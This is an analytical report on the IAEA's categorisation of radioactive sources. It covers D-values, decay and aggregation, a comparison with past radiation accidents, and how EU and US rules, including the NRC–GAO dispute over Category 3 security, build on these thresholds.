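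The reason for ytterbium-169 is weaker. The IAEA put it in Category 2 because industrial radiography has caused a relatively large number of accidental exposures. But iridium-192 has caused the most accidents with deterministic injuries, and a typical iridium radiography source has about 75 times the A/D ratio of a typical ytterbium one. Ytterbium sources can get lost in the same way, but most are below their D-value and so, on the IAEA's own model, should not cause a severe injury. The IAEA gave up some accuracy here to have one rule for all radiographers.

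For well logging, the single rule has the opposite effect. The IAEA put americium-beryllium sources in Category 3, one category less strict than their ratio implies, even though crews carry them from site to site, which would be a reason for more strictness. It gives no specific reason, but the caesium and californium sources used in well logging have typical ratios below 1, and Category 3 may be a compromise that keeps all well-logging sources in one category. The IAEA did explain a similar decision about fixed level gauges. The strongest cobalt gauges have a ratio of 12, but it kept them in Category 3 because typical gauges belong there and few people can get near the strong ones.

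For some uses, the sources vary too much to be given a fixed category. Caesium-137 sources in calibration facilities have ratios from 0.56 to 1,100, which would spread them over four categories. The IAEA also left plutonium-powered pacemakers unassigned, although their typical ratio of 1.9 would by itself classify them as dangerous sources.

A regulator who knows how someone uses a source can change its category. If the use is unknown, as may happen when a source crosses a border, the IAEA recommends using the A/D ratio to categorize it. A source can therefore change category even if its activity stays the same. For example, a typical iridium source for high dose rate brachytherapy is in Category 3 if a customs authority knows only its activity, and in Category 2 once a hospital has it.

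### Decay and sources stored together

If a regulator categorises by ratio, the category changes as the source decays. A source with a ratio R falls to a boundary B after

t = T × log₂(R/B)

where T is the half-life. One terabecquerel of iridium-192 has a ratio of 1/0.08 = 12.5, which puts it in Category 2. With a half-life of 74 days, it reaches a ratio of 10 after 74 × log₂(1.25), or about 24 days, and then drops into Category 3. It falls below 1 after about 270 days. A caesium-137 source with the same initial ratio would stay in Category 2 for almost ten years.

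The figure of 24 days is approximate because the IAEA gives D-values to one significant figure. A published value of 0.08 TBq could stand for anything from 0.075 to 0.085 TBq, so the crossing time could be from 17 to 31 days.

This crossing does not affect an industrial radiographer, because the assigned category stays at 2. The weakest iridium radiography source in the inventory has a ratio of 2.3 and is still in Category 2. With a fixed category, regulators do not have to revise licences every few weeks, but some users face stricter controls than the remaining activity would justify. For short-lived material in nuclear medicine, which is often unsealed, the IAEA lets regulators decide which activity to use in the calculation.

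Sources close together can form a larger hazard than any one of them, so the IAEA lets regulators add them up:

Aggregate A/D = Σₙ (Σᵢ Aᵢ,ₙ / Dₙ)

Here Aᵢ,ₙ is the activity of source i of radionuclide n, and Dₙ is the D-value of that radionuclide. The regulator adds the activities of all sources of each radionuclide, divides each total by that radionuclide's D-value, and adds the results.

An americium-beryllium source of 0.5 TBq has a ratio of 0.5/0.06 = 8.3, which is in Category 3. Two such sources in the same store have an aggregate ratio of 1/0.06 = 16.7, which puts the store in Category 2. Many weak sources can also add up to a higher category. A typical moisture detector has a ratio of 0.031, far below the dangerous level, but 33 of them in one room have an aggregate ratio slightly above 1, which puts the room in Category 3.

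Adding the ratios of different radionuclides can overstate the danger. Suppose a store contains 0.5 TBq of americium-241 and 0.06 TBq of cobalt-60. Their ratios are 8.3 and 2, which add up to 10.3, so the store is in Category 2, which starts at 10. However, americium's D-value is for dispersed material and cobalt's is for an intact source. The total is below 10 both if the two sources stay intact (0.5/8 + 0.06/0.03, or about 2.1) and if they both disperse (0.5/0.06 + 0.06/30, or about 8.3).

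The IAEA's formula never gives a lower total than either calculation, because it divides by the smaller of the two dangerous amounts. This makes it a safe shortcut, but a store whose total reaches a category boundary may be less dangerous than a single source with the same ratio.

The IAEA does not set a distance within which sources count as together. Its examples are sources in the same room or building, or in the same storage enclosure. It also warns that a group of sources may have different safety implications during manufacture than in use. The regulator therefore decides whether to aggregate, and two regulators could reasonably treat the same building differently.

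### Whether the ranking is "risk based"

The IAEA describes the system in the Safety Guide as "a risk based ranking". Risk usually combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The A/D ratio reflects only how bad the harm could be if control of a source failed, so it is the same for a source in a guarded vault and an identical source in an unlocked van.

The IAEA explains in a footnote that it uses "risk" in a broad sense that includes "hazard, danger or chance" of harm. The label is correct under that definition, but it would also be correct for a list of poisons ranked by lethal dose. The IAEA describes the guide's objective more precisely, as ranking sources by "their potential to cause harm to human health".

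The risk approach to D-values uses a dose that would injure 5% of the people who received it. This figure is the probability of injury after exposure and doesn't include the probability of exposure. The assigned categories are closer to risk in the usual sense, because they take account of mobility, supervision and past accidents, which are all relevant to how often control fails. But the IAEA weighed these factors by judgement and did not estimate any frequencies.

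The difference matters for industrial radiography. A typical cobalt-60 irradiator has about 100,000 times the A/D ratio of a typical iridium radiography source. But radiographers work with the source outside its shield, so a ranking by expected injuries might well put radiography near the top. In 2003 the IAEA moved radiography down from Category 1 to Category 2, although it called the new system compatible with the old one.

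Leaving the probability of losing control out of the ratio makes sense because the category helps determine the controls on a source, and those controls affect that probability. If regulators ranked sources by how often people lose them, a well-guarded irradiator would rank low, which would be an argument for removing its guards. Ranking by the harm that would follow a loss of control avoids this circularity. It also lets countries with very different accident rates use the same list, which was important to the IAEA because it wanted a system that would work everywhere.

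"Hazard based" would therefore describe the ratio more accurately. To assign the categories, experts ranked sources by hazard and adjusted the ranking for likelihood. This adjustment makes the categories more realistic in some cases, but it always makes them harder to check.

### Revisions since 2005

RS-G-1.9 still appears to be in force in its original form. In April 2026 GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, still listed the edition of 15 August 2005 among the IAEA's standards. The IAEA wrote in that edition that it reviews its standards five years after publication to decide whether they need revision. The guide is now 21 years old, more than four times that interval.

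The IAEA does not seem to be replacing RS-G-1.9, though the evidence is not conclusive. In August 2025 its web page of current projects, *Safety standards under development*, listed no revision of the guide among projects DS537 to DS556. Projects DS558 to DS560, which the IAEA had begun drafting by March 2026, do not include one either. A revision could still exist as an older project with a lower number.

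The guide's age alone does not mean that a revision is due. In its long-term plan for the safety standards, the IAEA (2025) says that the decision to revise a standard should follow from a review of its content, "rather than the time that has elapsed". The IAEA also values stability, because countries copy parts of the standards into their own regulations.

Two current projects could affect the categories. RS-G-1.9 takes its definition of a dangerous source from emergency requirements that have the same title as DS558, so if DS558 changes that definition, the D-values could change too. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) for DS556 proposes a new guide on unsealed sources, for which RS-G-1.9 leaves much to the regulator's judgement.

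The D-values also seem to be unchanged since 2006. The IAEA still offered the 2006 publication on its website in July 2025, and there is no sign of a later edition. The values had changed at least once before then. The D-value of germanium-68, a radionuclide in sources that check medical scanners, was 0.7 TBq in the 2003 document and 0.07 TBq in the 2005 guide. The same activity of germanium-68 therefore counted as ten times more dangerous, though typical scanner-checking sources stayed in Category 5. The IAEA published the full calculation a year after the guide.

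The drafters rejected the transport regulations' A1 and A2 values in favour of D-values, but those regulations have been updated more recently. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a new edition on 21 November 2025, according to the *RSS Summary Meeting Report* (2025) from the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body. The D-values still rest on dose criteria that predate the ICRP's 2011 threshold for cataract.

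## The D-values checked against accidents

If the D-values are right, uncontrolled sources should begin to cause severe injuries at an A/D ratio of about 1. The IAEA had good reason to test this, because it estimated that different data and assumptions could easily change its results by a factor of ten or more. In 2006 it compared the D-values with 16 accidents involving lost or stolen sources.

The comparison uses D1-values, which are for intact sources. Each is the lower of the results from the 10-hour pocket scenario and the 100-hour room scenario. Padilla, Olivas and colleagues (2022), in *Calculation of Dangerous Values for Radionuclides Considered by the IAEA Code of Conduct*, work through both for caesium-137. In the pocket scenario, each becquerel gives the nearby tissue 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ Gy per second, so the activity that delivers 25 Gy in 36,000 seconds is

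25 / (36,000 × 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 1.18 × 10¹¹ Bq, or 0.118 TBq

The room scenario gives 0.289 TBq. The pocket result is lower, so it sets the D1-value, which the IAEA rounds to 0.1 TBq.

### Goiânia

The best-known accident in the comparison began when a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises in about late 1985. *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (IAEA, 1988) reports that the clinic left a caesium-137 teletherapy machine behind without telling the licensing authority, and that the old building was later partly demolished. Two people who thought the machine might have scrap value took its source assembly home and broke the capsule while trying to dismantle the assembly. The capsule contained 50.9 TBq of caesium chloride, a salt that dissolves and spreads easily.

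They sold the remains to a junkyard owner, who noticed that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. Some people daubed the powder on their skin or ate with contaminated hands. Within five days some of them had stomach and bowel symptoms, which nobody at first recognised as radiation sickness. Eventually one of them suspected the capsule and took what was left of it to the city's health department.

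The authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them. Radiation burned 28 people, according to the IAEA, and four died within four weeks of entering hospital. Chromosome damage in their blood cells suggested whole-body doses of 4.5 Gy to more than 6 Gy. Two other patients survived similar doses.

These outcomes roughly fit the IAEA's dose-response model for marrow failure. In the model, patients who receive supportive care have a 50% risk of death from a brief dose of 4.5 Gy and about a 98% risk from 6 Gy. The risks are lower if the dose is spread over several days.

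Goiânia is a much weaker test of the D-value. The IAEA lists the source at 50 TBq, 500 times the D1-value of caesium-137. Four deaths from such a strong source would be no more surprising if the D1-value were 1 TBq instead of 0.1 TBq. To locate the threshold, we need data from accidents with much weaker sources.

### Lilo

The weakest source in the comparison, relative to its D1-value, comes from Lilo, a military training centre about 25 km east of Tbilisi, Georgia. Soviet troops had used the site for civil defence training. The Georgian army took it over in 1992 but received no inventory of the radiation sources there, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lilo* (2000).

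Most of the affected soldiers developed skin lesions between April and August 1997, though one had fallen ill in June 1996. Army doctors could not identify the cause of the lesions, which looked like heat burns, allergic reactions or inflamed blood vessels. Georgian physicians suggested radiation in June 1997, but a medical council did not accept the diagnosis. Specialists from Moscow confirmed it about two months later.

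Searchers found 12 caesium-137 sources at the site, two of them strong enough to matter here. One, a 164 GBq metal cylinder about 12 mm long, was in the pocket of a soldier's winter coat. The other, of 126 GBq, lay about 30 cm under a soccer field. Eleven soldiers had radiation injuries, one of them with 33 separate lesions, and several needed repeated plastic surgery. All of them had left hospital by 1998, but some of their ulcers came back.

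The two sources have A/D1 ratios of about 1.6 and 1.3, or 1.4 and 1.1 with the unrounded D1-value. At first sight, this seems to confirm the D-values, since severe injuries appear close to the activity at which the IAEA predicted them.

But the soldiers' exposures probably took place over 60 to 300 days, whereas the pocket scenario lasts 10 hours. The IAEA could not establish which source had injured which soldier, how far away it had been or how long each exposure had lasted, and the patients did not want to discuss the circumstances. Lilo therefore shows that a source slightly above its D1-value can cause severe injury, but not that it can do so in 10 hours.

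The Lilo accident also does not confirm the 25 Gy criterion for dead tissue, because investigators assumed that the edge of one soldier's thigh wound had received 25 Gy when they reconstructed the dose. From this they calculated a dose of 150 Gy at the centre.

### The rest of the record

The table shows 12 of the 16 accidents that the IAEA compared with its D1-values. The last ratio is the listed activity divided by the recommended D1-value.

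| Accident | Radionuclide | Activity (TBq) | A/D1 given by the IAEA | A/D1 recalculated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | Cobalt-60 | 23.5 | 783 | 783 | Severe injury, life-threatening exposure |
| Samut Prakarn, Thailand | Cobalt-60 | 15 | 500 | 500 | 3 deaths |
| Goiânia, Brazil | Caesium-137 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 4 deaths |
| Thermoelectric generators, Georgia | Strontium-90 | 1,000 | 200 | 250 | 1 death, severe injury |
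| Tammiku, Estonia | Caesium-137 | 7.4 | 74 | 74 | 1 death |
| Yanango, Peru | Iridium-192 | 1.37 | 17 | 17 | Severe injury |
| Radiography accident, "Case 20" | Iridium-192 | 1.2 | 13.8 | 15 | 8 deaths |
| China | Cobalt-60 | 0.37 | 12 | 12 | 2 deaths |
| United States | Iridium-192 | 1 | 11 | 12.5 | Severe injury |
| Radiography accident, "Case 43" | Iridium-192 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Severe injury |
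| Gilan, Iran | Iridium-192 | 0.185 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Severe injury |
| Lilo, Georgia | Caesium-137 | 0.12–0.16 | 1.2–1.6 | 1.2–1.6 | Severe injury |

Some of the IAEA's ratios do not match its D1-values. For strontium-90, it divided by 5 TBq, the result of the risk approach, although its recommended value is 4 TBq. Four of the iridium ratios fit a divisor of about 0.087 TBq better than the listed 0.08 TBq. Correcting these ratios does not move any accident into a different category.

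The IAEA's entry for the Georgian generator, which lists two exposed people and an activity of 1,000 TBq, may also be out of date. It may refer to the accident near the village of Lia in December 2001. The IAEA later reported that three people had found the sources in that accident and gave the activity as 1,295 TBq.

No accident on the list has a ratio below 1. Five, including one in Japan that the table above leaves out, have ratios between 1 and 10. None of these killed anyone, but all caused severe injuries or life-threatening exposures. Of the 11 with ratios above 10, six were fatal, killing 19 people in total. If deaths were unrelated to the ratio, the chance that all six fatal accidents would be among the 11 with the highest ratios would be about 6%. This modestly supports the boundary between Categories 2 and 3, which the IAEA had set at 10 without a calculation.

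The accidents don't support the boundary at 1,000 in the same way, because none of the A/D1 ratios reaches it. The Georgian generators would reach 1,000 on the ordinary A/D ratio, since strontium-90's D-value is 1 TBq. But that value is for dispersed material, and these sources injured people from outside the body.

The ratio also doesn't account for how long people stayed near a source. The accident in Istanbul had the highest ratio but killed nobody. A source with a fiftieth of that ratio killed eight people, who may have been in a room with it for up to four months.

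### The margin below a lethal source

The IAEA concluded from these accidents that its criteria are about a tenth to a hundredth of the level at which lethal doses have occurred. The fatal accidents have ratios from 12 to 500, so this is roughly right for activity. But only the lower end of that range matters for safety, because a death at a ratio of 500 does not show that a source at a ratio of 50 would be safe.

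The IAEA also wrote that the smallest lost source to kill members of the public was the 1.2 TBq iridium source in Case 20. But its list includes the two deaths in China from a 0.37 TBq cobalt source, which had a lower activity and a lower A/D1 ratio.

The margin is narrower for dose rate, because the dose rates in the fatal whole-body exposures were probably only one to five times the room scenario's 10 mGy per hour.

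The source in the China accident produced about 50 mGy per hour at one metre, so a cobalt source of about 0.074 TBq would produce 10 mGy per hour. That activity is two and a half times the D1-value of cobalt-60, because the stricter pocket scenario sets that value. The twelvefold margin in activity is therefore a factor of five in dose rate multiplied by a factor of two and a half from the pocket scenario.

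The deaths in China also fit the marrow model. The source was in the room for two weeks, and at 50 mGy per hour, someone who received supportive care would reach a 50% risk of death after about 130 hours, or five and a half days.

### How much the accidents can prove

The accidents support the claim that the D1-values are not much too strict better than the claim that they are strict enough. If the true dangerous activities were ten times higher than the D1-values, the sources in the five accidents with ratios between 1 and 4 would have been well below the danger level, yet all five accidents caused severe injuries or life-threatening exposures. Long exposure might explain the harm at Lilo, but it probably does not explain the harm in Japan, where someone handled the source and kept it in a room for only six days.

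If the D1-values were too high, we would expect some severe injuries at ratios below 1. The IAEA lists none, but such injuries would be easy to miss. At Lilo, 11 soldiers in the same unit had severe injuries, and doctors still took months to identify the cause. A single person hurt by a weaker source might never get a correct diagnosis.

Two cases outside the list involved sources close to the D-value. In one, a father placed a caesium-137 source in his son's bed and earphones over weeks or months. The boy needed surgery and lost the function of his testicles. The father had a licence for 0.14 TBq, but nobody could determine how much of it he used, so the ratio of activity to D-value may have been anywhere up to 1.4. The IAEA says this may be the smallest uncontrolled source to have caused an injury that reduced someone's quality of life.

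In the other, at Indiana, Pennsylvania, in 1992, a 0.13 TBq iridium source for brachytherapy remained inside a patient for four days and killed her. Its ratio was 1.6, far below 12, the lowest ratio for a fatal accident on the list. The IAEA mentions the case but leaves it out of the comparison. This is arguably reasonable, since neither the pocket nor the room scenario describes a source inside the body. But hospitals use such sources routinely, and the death shows that a source with a ratio just above 1 can kill if it is close enough for long enough.

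The list also cannot be used to estimate how often a lost source injures someone. For that, the IAEA would need to count lost sources that people recovered without harm, as well as those that caused injuries. Accidents with no victims rarely lead to a medical investigation, so a list drawn from published accident reports will consist mostly of accidents that injured people.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the IAEA used some of the same accidents to design its scenarios. It cited Lilo and Yanango for the effect of a source in a pocket on tissue, and it cited Gilan when it assumed that the source would move around. The dose rate in Case 20 supported its choice of 10 mGy per hour for the room scenario. Four deaths in a Mexican family also contributed to the evidence on dose rate, but the list leaves out that case, so it is not counted twice.

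The comparison still has some value despite this reuse, because the IAEA did not adjust the D1-values to match the accidents, and its dose factors came from separate physical calculations. But an independent test would need accidents that had played no part in choosing the scenarios, and the IAEA had few cases it could set aside for that purpose.

### Material that has escaped

All 16 accidents involved cobalt-60, caesium-137, strontium-90 or iridium-192, and the IAEA compared them only with D1-values. But for 74 of the 369 radionuclides it analysed, the D-value comes from a scenario in which the material disperses.

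Goiânia is the only accident on the list that offers a real check on those scenarios. The D2-value of caesium-137, the amount that should be dangerous if dispersed, is 20 TBq, and the source was about two and a half times as strong. One death there resulted from material inside the body, the only such accidental death the IAEA identified. This is reassuring, but the IAEA also used Goiânia to set its assumption about how much material a person swallows. It had no accident for checking the D-values of americium-241 or plutonium-239.

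For dispersed material, the main remaining check is the agreement between the expert and risk approaches. The IAEA treated differences of less than a factor of five as negligible. It reported that in only three cases did the expert approach give a D2-value less than half that of the risk approach, and it was never less than a fifth.

Its own figures show larger differences. The ratios it lists put the expert value at less than half the risk value for 21 entries. The two values are 50 and 900 TBq for carbon-14, a factor of 18, and 60 and 500 TBq for nickel-63, a factor of about eight.

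In all these cases the expert approach is stricter, and the choice can change a source's category. For americium-beryllium, the risk approach gives a D-value of 0.2 TBq instead of 0.06 TBq. That would lower the ratio of a typical well-logging source from 12 to 3.7 and put it in Category 3, where the IAEA had already placed it by assignment.

### Harm below the D-value

In January 2023 a 19 GBq caesium-137 capsule from a mining gauge fell off a lorry somewhere along a 1,400 km route in Western Australia. The capsule was smaller than a fingernail. Searchers found it beside the road on 1 February, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

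The capsule's ratio was 0.19, which is in Category 4, so the outcome fits the IAEA's prediction. But a passer-by who had kept it could have been badly hurt. With the dose factor Padilla and colleagues use, the capsule would deliver 25 Gy to the tissue beside a pocket in about 62 hours, or eight days if someone carried it for eight hours a day. The D-value is therefore a threshold for a particular length of exposure, and a weaker source can cause the same injury if it goes unnoticed for longer.

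The dangerous amount can be much lower still when someone intends harm. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in London in November 2006 after drinking tea that contained polonium-210. He swallowed about 4 GBq, according to later estimates, which is roughly 7% of polonium-210's D-value of 60 GBq.

Litvinenko's death does not show that the IAEA miscalculated, because its ingestion scenario assumes that a person accidentally swallows only one part in 100,000 of the material. For polonium at its D-value, that is 0.6 MBq, several thousand times less than Litvinenko swallowed. Three months before he died, the IAEA published a caveat that less than the D-value can harm someone who swallows it deliberately, which applies equally to someone who is poisoned. A government that secured only sources at or above their D-values would not secure the amount that killed him.

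## The controls each category triggers

Governments that use the IAEA's categories set their main controls at the D-value or at a multiple of it. The category indicates how badly a source could hurt someone, but the IAEA can only advise, so each government decides what the owner must do. Owners of identical sources can therefore have very different duties in different countries.

### The Code of Conduct

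The IAEA's broadest advice is its Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources. A working group drafted the first version at meetings in March and July 2000 (IAEA, 2003). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments worried more that terrorists might use explosives to scatter radioactive material (a "dirty bomb"). The IAEA strengthened the Code in response, and its Board approved the new text in September 2003.

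The Code is not legally binding. A workshop of African countries in Addis Ababa asked for a binding text in April 2001, according to the drafting history in a copy of the Code from ANSTO, Australia's nuclear science organisation. The IAEA's General Conference instead urged each state to write to the Director General in support of the agency's work on safety and security. More than 130 member states have given the Code political support, according to the IAEA's *Codes of Conduct*.

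The Code covers Categories 1 to 3, which are sources with an A/D ratio of at least 1. It asks every state to keep a national register that includes at least Categories 1 and 2. Its import and export provisions apply only to those two categories. Before allowing such an export, a government should make sure that the buyer has a licence and that the buyer's country can regulate the source. Under separate IAEA guidance, the importing country should also receive notice before shipment and, for Category 1, should first give its consent.

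A typical caesium-137 level gauge has a ratio of 1.9, which puts it in Category 3. Under the Code, a government should regulate the gauge throughout its life, but need not enter it in a national register or notify another country before the gauge is exported there.

### Security levels

The IAEA gives more specific advice on theft and sabotage in Nuclear Security Series No. 11-G, *Security of Radioactive Material in Use and Storage and of Associated Facilities*, which it revised in 2019. The guide has three security levels. As a starting point, it assigns Category 1 sources to Level A, Category 2 sources to Level B and Category 3 sources to Level C. For Categories 4 and 5, the IAEA relies on the ordinary control measures in its safety standards.

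Each level has a goal. In the first edition, from 2009, Level A was meant to prevent unauthorised removal of a source, Level B to minimise the likelihood of it, and Level C to reduce that likelihood. Owners pursue these goals by detecting intruders, delaying them and arranging a response. At Level A, the barriers should delay a thief long enough after the alarm for responders to interrupt the theft.

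None of these goals is quantified. The IAEA calculated the D-values, but not how unlikely theft must be at Level B or how long a door must resist a break-in. Regulators must also consider local threats and how vulnerable a site is, which the A/D ratio leaves out. The harm model therefore justifies the ranking of the levels much better than any particular lock or alarm.

### European law

In the European Union, the D-value itself is a legal threshold. Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which member states had to write into national law by February 2018, sets special duties for "high-activity sealed sources", meaning sealed sources whose activity equals or exceeds the value in the directive's Annex III. The annex lists the D-values of common radionuclides, such as 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 0.1 TBq for caesium-137. For other radionuclides, it refers to the IAEA's 2006 publication.

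Anyone who wants a licence for such a source must first show how they will manage it safely once they no longer need it. The plan must include financial security in case the owner goes bankrupt. The owner must keep records of the source, check regularly that it is still in place and test it for leaks. The manufacturer must give it a unique number, and the national authority must keep its own records. Some of these duties would have helped at Goiânia, where a clinic abandoned its teletherapy source.

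The EU previously used a different harm model, set out in a 2003 directive, which put the high-activity threshold at one hundredth of the transport regulations' A1 value. The IAEA's drafters had rejected that value. The switch to D-values raised the threshold from 0.02 to 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 and from 0.004 to 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, but lowered it from 0.1 to 0.06 TBq for americium-241. As a result, a 0.05 TBq caesium source lost its high-activity status and a 0.08 TBq americium source gained it, although the danger from each was unchanged.

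The annex cites the 2006 edition of the D-values. If the IAEA lowered its values because of new evidence on cataracts, the old ones would probably still apply in EU law until legislators amended it.

### American law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares the regulation of commercial sources with 40 "agreement states", which have taken over much of its authority within their borders. The NRC and these states together oversee about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). The main security rules for these quantities are in Part 37 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

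Part 37 covers 16 radioactive materials. The NRC's *Appendix A to Part 37* sets the thresholds for caesium-137 at 100 TBq for Category 1 and 1 TBq for Category 2, which are 1,000 and 10 times its D-value. The NRC adopted the IAEA's boundaries but not the categories the IAEA assigned to particular uses. An americium-beryllium source for well logging typically has an activity 12 times its D-value, so Part 37 treats it as Category 2, although the IAEA puts this use in Category 3. The IAEA puts a typical ytterbium-169 radiography source in Category 2, but its activity is only 0.62 times its D-value, far too low for Part 37 to apply.

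The rules apply to an "aggregated" quantity, so several smaller sources can together trigger them. The IAEA leaves regulators to decide when sources count as aggregated. Under Part 37, they do if a person could reach them all by breaching a single physical barrier.

Owners of a Category 1 or 2 quantity must investigate and fingerprint anyone who will have unescorted access to it. They must coordinate with local police and retrain their staff at least once a year, and test their alarms. They must also immediately detect any attempt to remove a Category 1 quantity, and confirm at least once a week that a Category 2 quantity is still there.

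Other rules apply when a source changes owners. A seller must check the buyer's licence with the regulator or through the NRC's online verification system, which applies to about 11,000 transfers a year. The NRC also requires owners to report each transaction to its National Source Tracking System by the end of the next business day.

Most of this stops at the bottom of Category 2.

| American control | Category 2 | Category 3 |
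|---|---|---|
| Licence to possess the material | Required | Required |
| Site visit before an unknown applicant gets a licence | Required | Required |
| Seller's check on the buyer's licence | With the regulator or the NRC's online system | A copy of the licence is enough |
| Entry in the national tracking system | Required | Not required |
| Fingerprinting for access without an escort | Required | Not required under Part 37 |
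| Weekly check that the material is there | Required | Not required under Part 37 |

Category 3 owners still have to control and account for their material and report losses or thefts. But the IAEA calls sources in this category dangerous, and the gap between the two columns has caused almost twenty years of dispute.

### The dispute over Category 3

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested whether people with no legitimate use for radioactive material could buy it. For its report *Nuclear Security* (2016), GAO investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied for licences for a source just below the Category 2 threshold. Officials who visited the premises refused two of the applications. GAO obtained the third licence, and sellers then committed to selling it several Category 3 quantities that together made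 up a Category 2 quantity.

Investigators tried again for GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), this time with forged licences. Two American vendors accepted the forgeries and shipped Category 3 quantities. GAO refused both shipments on delivery, so the material never left the control of the shippers and vendors. The purchases showed that a buyer might again have accumulated a Category 2 quantity. A foreign vendor contacted the state regulator about the licence, although it had no duty to do so. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

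These attempts are too few to show how often a fraudulent buyer would succeed, but they show where the controls failed. In 2016 an official accepted a fictitious company's assurances. The NRC responded in 2019 with stricter guidance on site visits, and GAO now considers its recommendation on that point implemented. In 2022 there was no application, so there was no site visit. Only one vendor called the regulator, and that call uncovered the fraud.

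Even if everyone agreed that a single Category 3 source needed no extra protection, several could still add up to a Category 2 quantity. A regulator can add up the sources in one storeroom, but can add up purchases from different sellers only if someone records them. The NRC acknowledges in its *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* that its tracking system would not have revealed GAO's purchases. If a Category 2 quantity justifies fingerprinting, that protection is weaker when someone can collect the same quantity in smaller lots.

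In 2022, the NRC agreed with GAO that sellers should check Category 3 licences with the regulator, but it refused to order this immediately, although it had the authority. Its officials thought the consequences of a dirty bomb with Category 3 material would be too small to justify an order. GAO disagreed, partly because it also counts economic damage and deaths during an evacuation.

The NRC's position was firmer by June 2025. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability*, enclosed with a letter of 13 June, the agency wrote that its policy "continues to be based on potential health effects, not socioeconomic impacts". It disagreed that certain Category 3 materials needed more security. It also cited a task force of 14 federal agencies and one state organisation, which had found no significant gaps beyond those the government was already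 addressing. The NRC calls the members independent experts, but its chair or a delegate leads the task force under the 2005 law that created it.

Health effects alone do not determine where the threshold should be. A Category 3 source can, by definition, cause a permanent injury, so a threshold at a ratio of 1 would also reflect health effects. The NRC's choice of 10 also requires a judgement about which injuries are serious or likely enough to justify the cost of security.

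The NRC supports that judgement with a milder description of Category 3 than the IAEA's. It says a person would have to stay in contact with the source for days to weeks to die or be permanently injured, while the IAEA says permanent injury is possible after some hours of handling. The NRC also expects someone with ulcers or reddened skin to seek medical help, which would limit further injury. The soldiers at Lilo did see doctors, but the doctors took months to identify the cause.

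### Two tied votes

In 2009 the NRC's staff recommended tracking Category 3 sources nationally, but the commissioners split two to two, so nothing changed. In December 2021 the commissioners told the staff to write a rule on licence checks for these sources, though not on tracking.

The staff finished the draft in December 2022. It would have required anyone transferring a Category 3 quantity to check the recipient's licence through the online system or with the authority that issued it. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two again. The NRC ended the project the following month in a notice, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024).

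Little has changed since. In June 2025 the NRC reported that it planned to test QR codes and digital tokens by the end of fiscal year 2025 to make its documents harder to forge. By March 2026 it had not changed its position on Category 3. In June 2026 the head of GAO told the NRC's chairman in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the agency had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. GAO has also suggested that Congress direct the NRC to act. A House bill from February 2025 would require the NRC to consider economic consequences, but GAO noted that it had not moved beyond its first committee a year later.

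The NRC has proposed relaxing controls on the more dangerous categories. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations in May 2025, and the agency published proposed changes to Part 37 in April 2026. Owners would no longer have to check Category 2 material every week, reinvestigate staff every ten years or run a separate programme for testing alarms. They would coordinate with police and retrain staff every three years instead of every year, or sooner after certain changes.

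The NRC introduced the weekly check to catch thieves among an owner's employees. It now argues that many Category 2 sources are in daily use, so staff would soon notice if one were missing. That is reasonable for a radiography device that is used every day, but less so for one that stays in a store for a month. The owner would still have to monitor the store for unauthorised access, but the weekly check was meant to catch theft by employees who have authorised access.

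The NRC says that no owner has withdrawn anyone's access because of a reinvestigation since the requirement took effect in March 2013. But reinvestigations are done every ten years, so someone first cleared after that date would normally have had at most one by 2026. The record is too short to show that the checks are useless.

The final rule is behind schedule. In February 2026 the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave a publication date of 27 October 2026, but by September a tracker from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an American policy group, listed 31 March 2027. The proposed changes would not alter the activity thresholds, so the same caesium source would stay in Category 2, but its owner would have less to do.

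### What regulators gain from a shared number

The D-value makes rules from different legal systems easy to compare. One short table is enough when the rules use the A/D ratio, whereas limits that each regulator had chosen in becquerels would have to be compared one radionuclide at a time.

| Rule | Lowest A/D ratio covered |
|---|---|
| EU duties for high-activity sealed sources | 1 |
| Code of Conduct, general provisions | 1 |
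| Code of Conduct, national register and notice of exports | 10 |
| US Part 37 | 10 |
| Import and export guidance, importing country's consent | 1,000 |
| US duty to detect attempted removal immediately | 1,000 |

The EU's special duties start at a tenth of the activity that triggers Part 37, so the caesium level gauge with a ratio of 1.9 would need financial security in the EU but would not, on its own, require fingerprinting in the United States.

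A shared scale also helps regulators direct their effort. The IAEA intended the categories to guide priorities "within resource constraints". An agency that inspected every smoke detector as closely as a teletherapy machine would have little time left for the more dangerous sources. The NRC used this reasoning to defend paper licences. In 2008 it found that replacing all 20,000 would be impractical and too expensive, so it required direct checks only for the two highest categories.

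Inspectors can also check most cases quickly. They need the radionuclide, its activity on a given date and its half-life, and two inspectors with the same certificate should get the same ratio. They don't have to understand the dose-response model or guess what a thief might do. They are more likely to disagree about aggregation, where someone has to decide what counts as one barrier or one store.

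But an error in a D-value carries over to every threshold based on it. The EU and US thresholds for caesium-137 both come from the same D-value. If that value were three times too high, both thresholds would also be three times too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Sharp thresholds also put nearly identical sources under very different controls. If a gamma source's D-value comes from the room scenario, a source with a ratio of 10 would give someone a 5% risk of death in about 36 hours. A source 1% weaker would take about 25 minutes longer. The United States requires the owner to fingerprint staff, and tracks the source, only if the ratio is at least 10.

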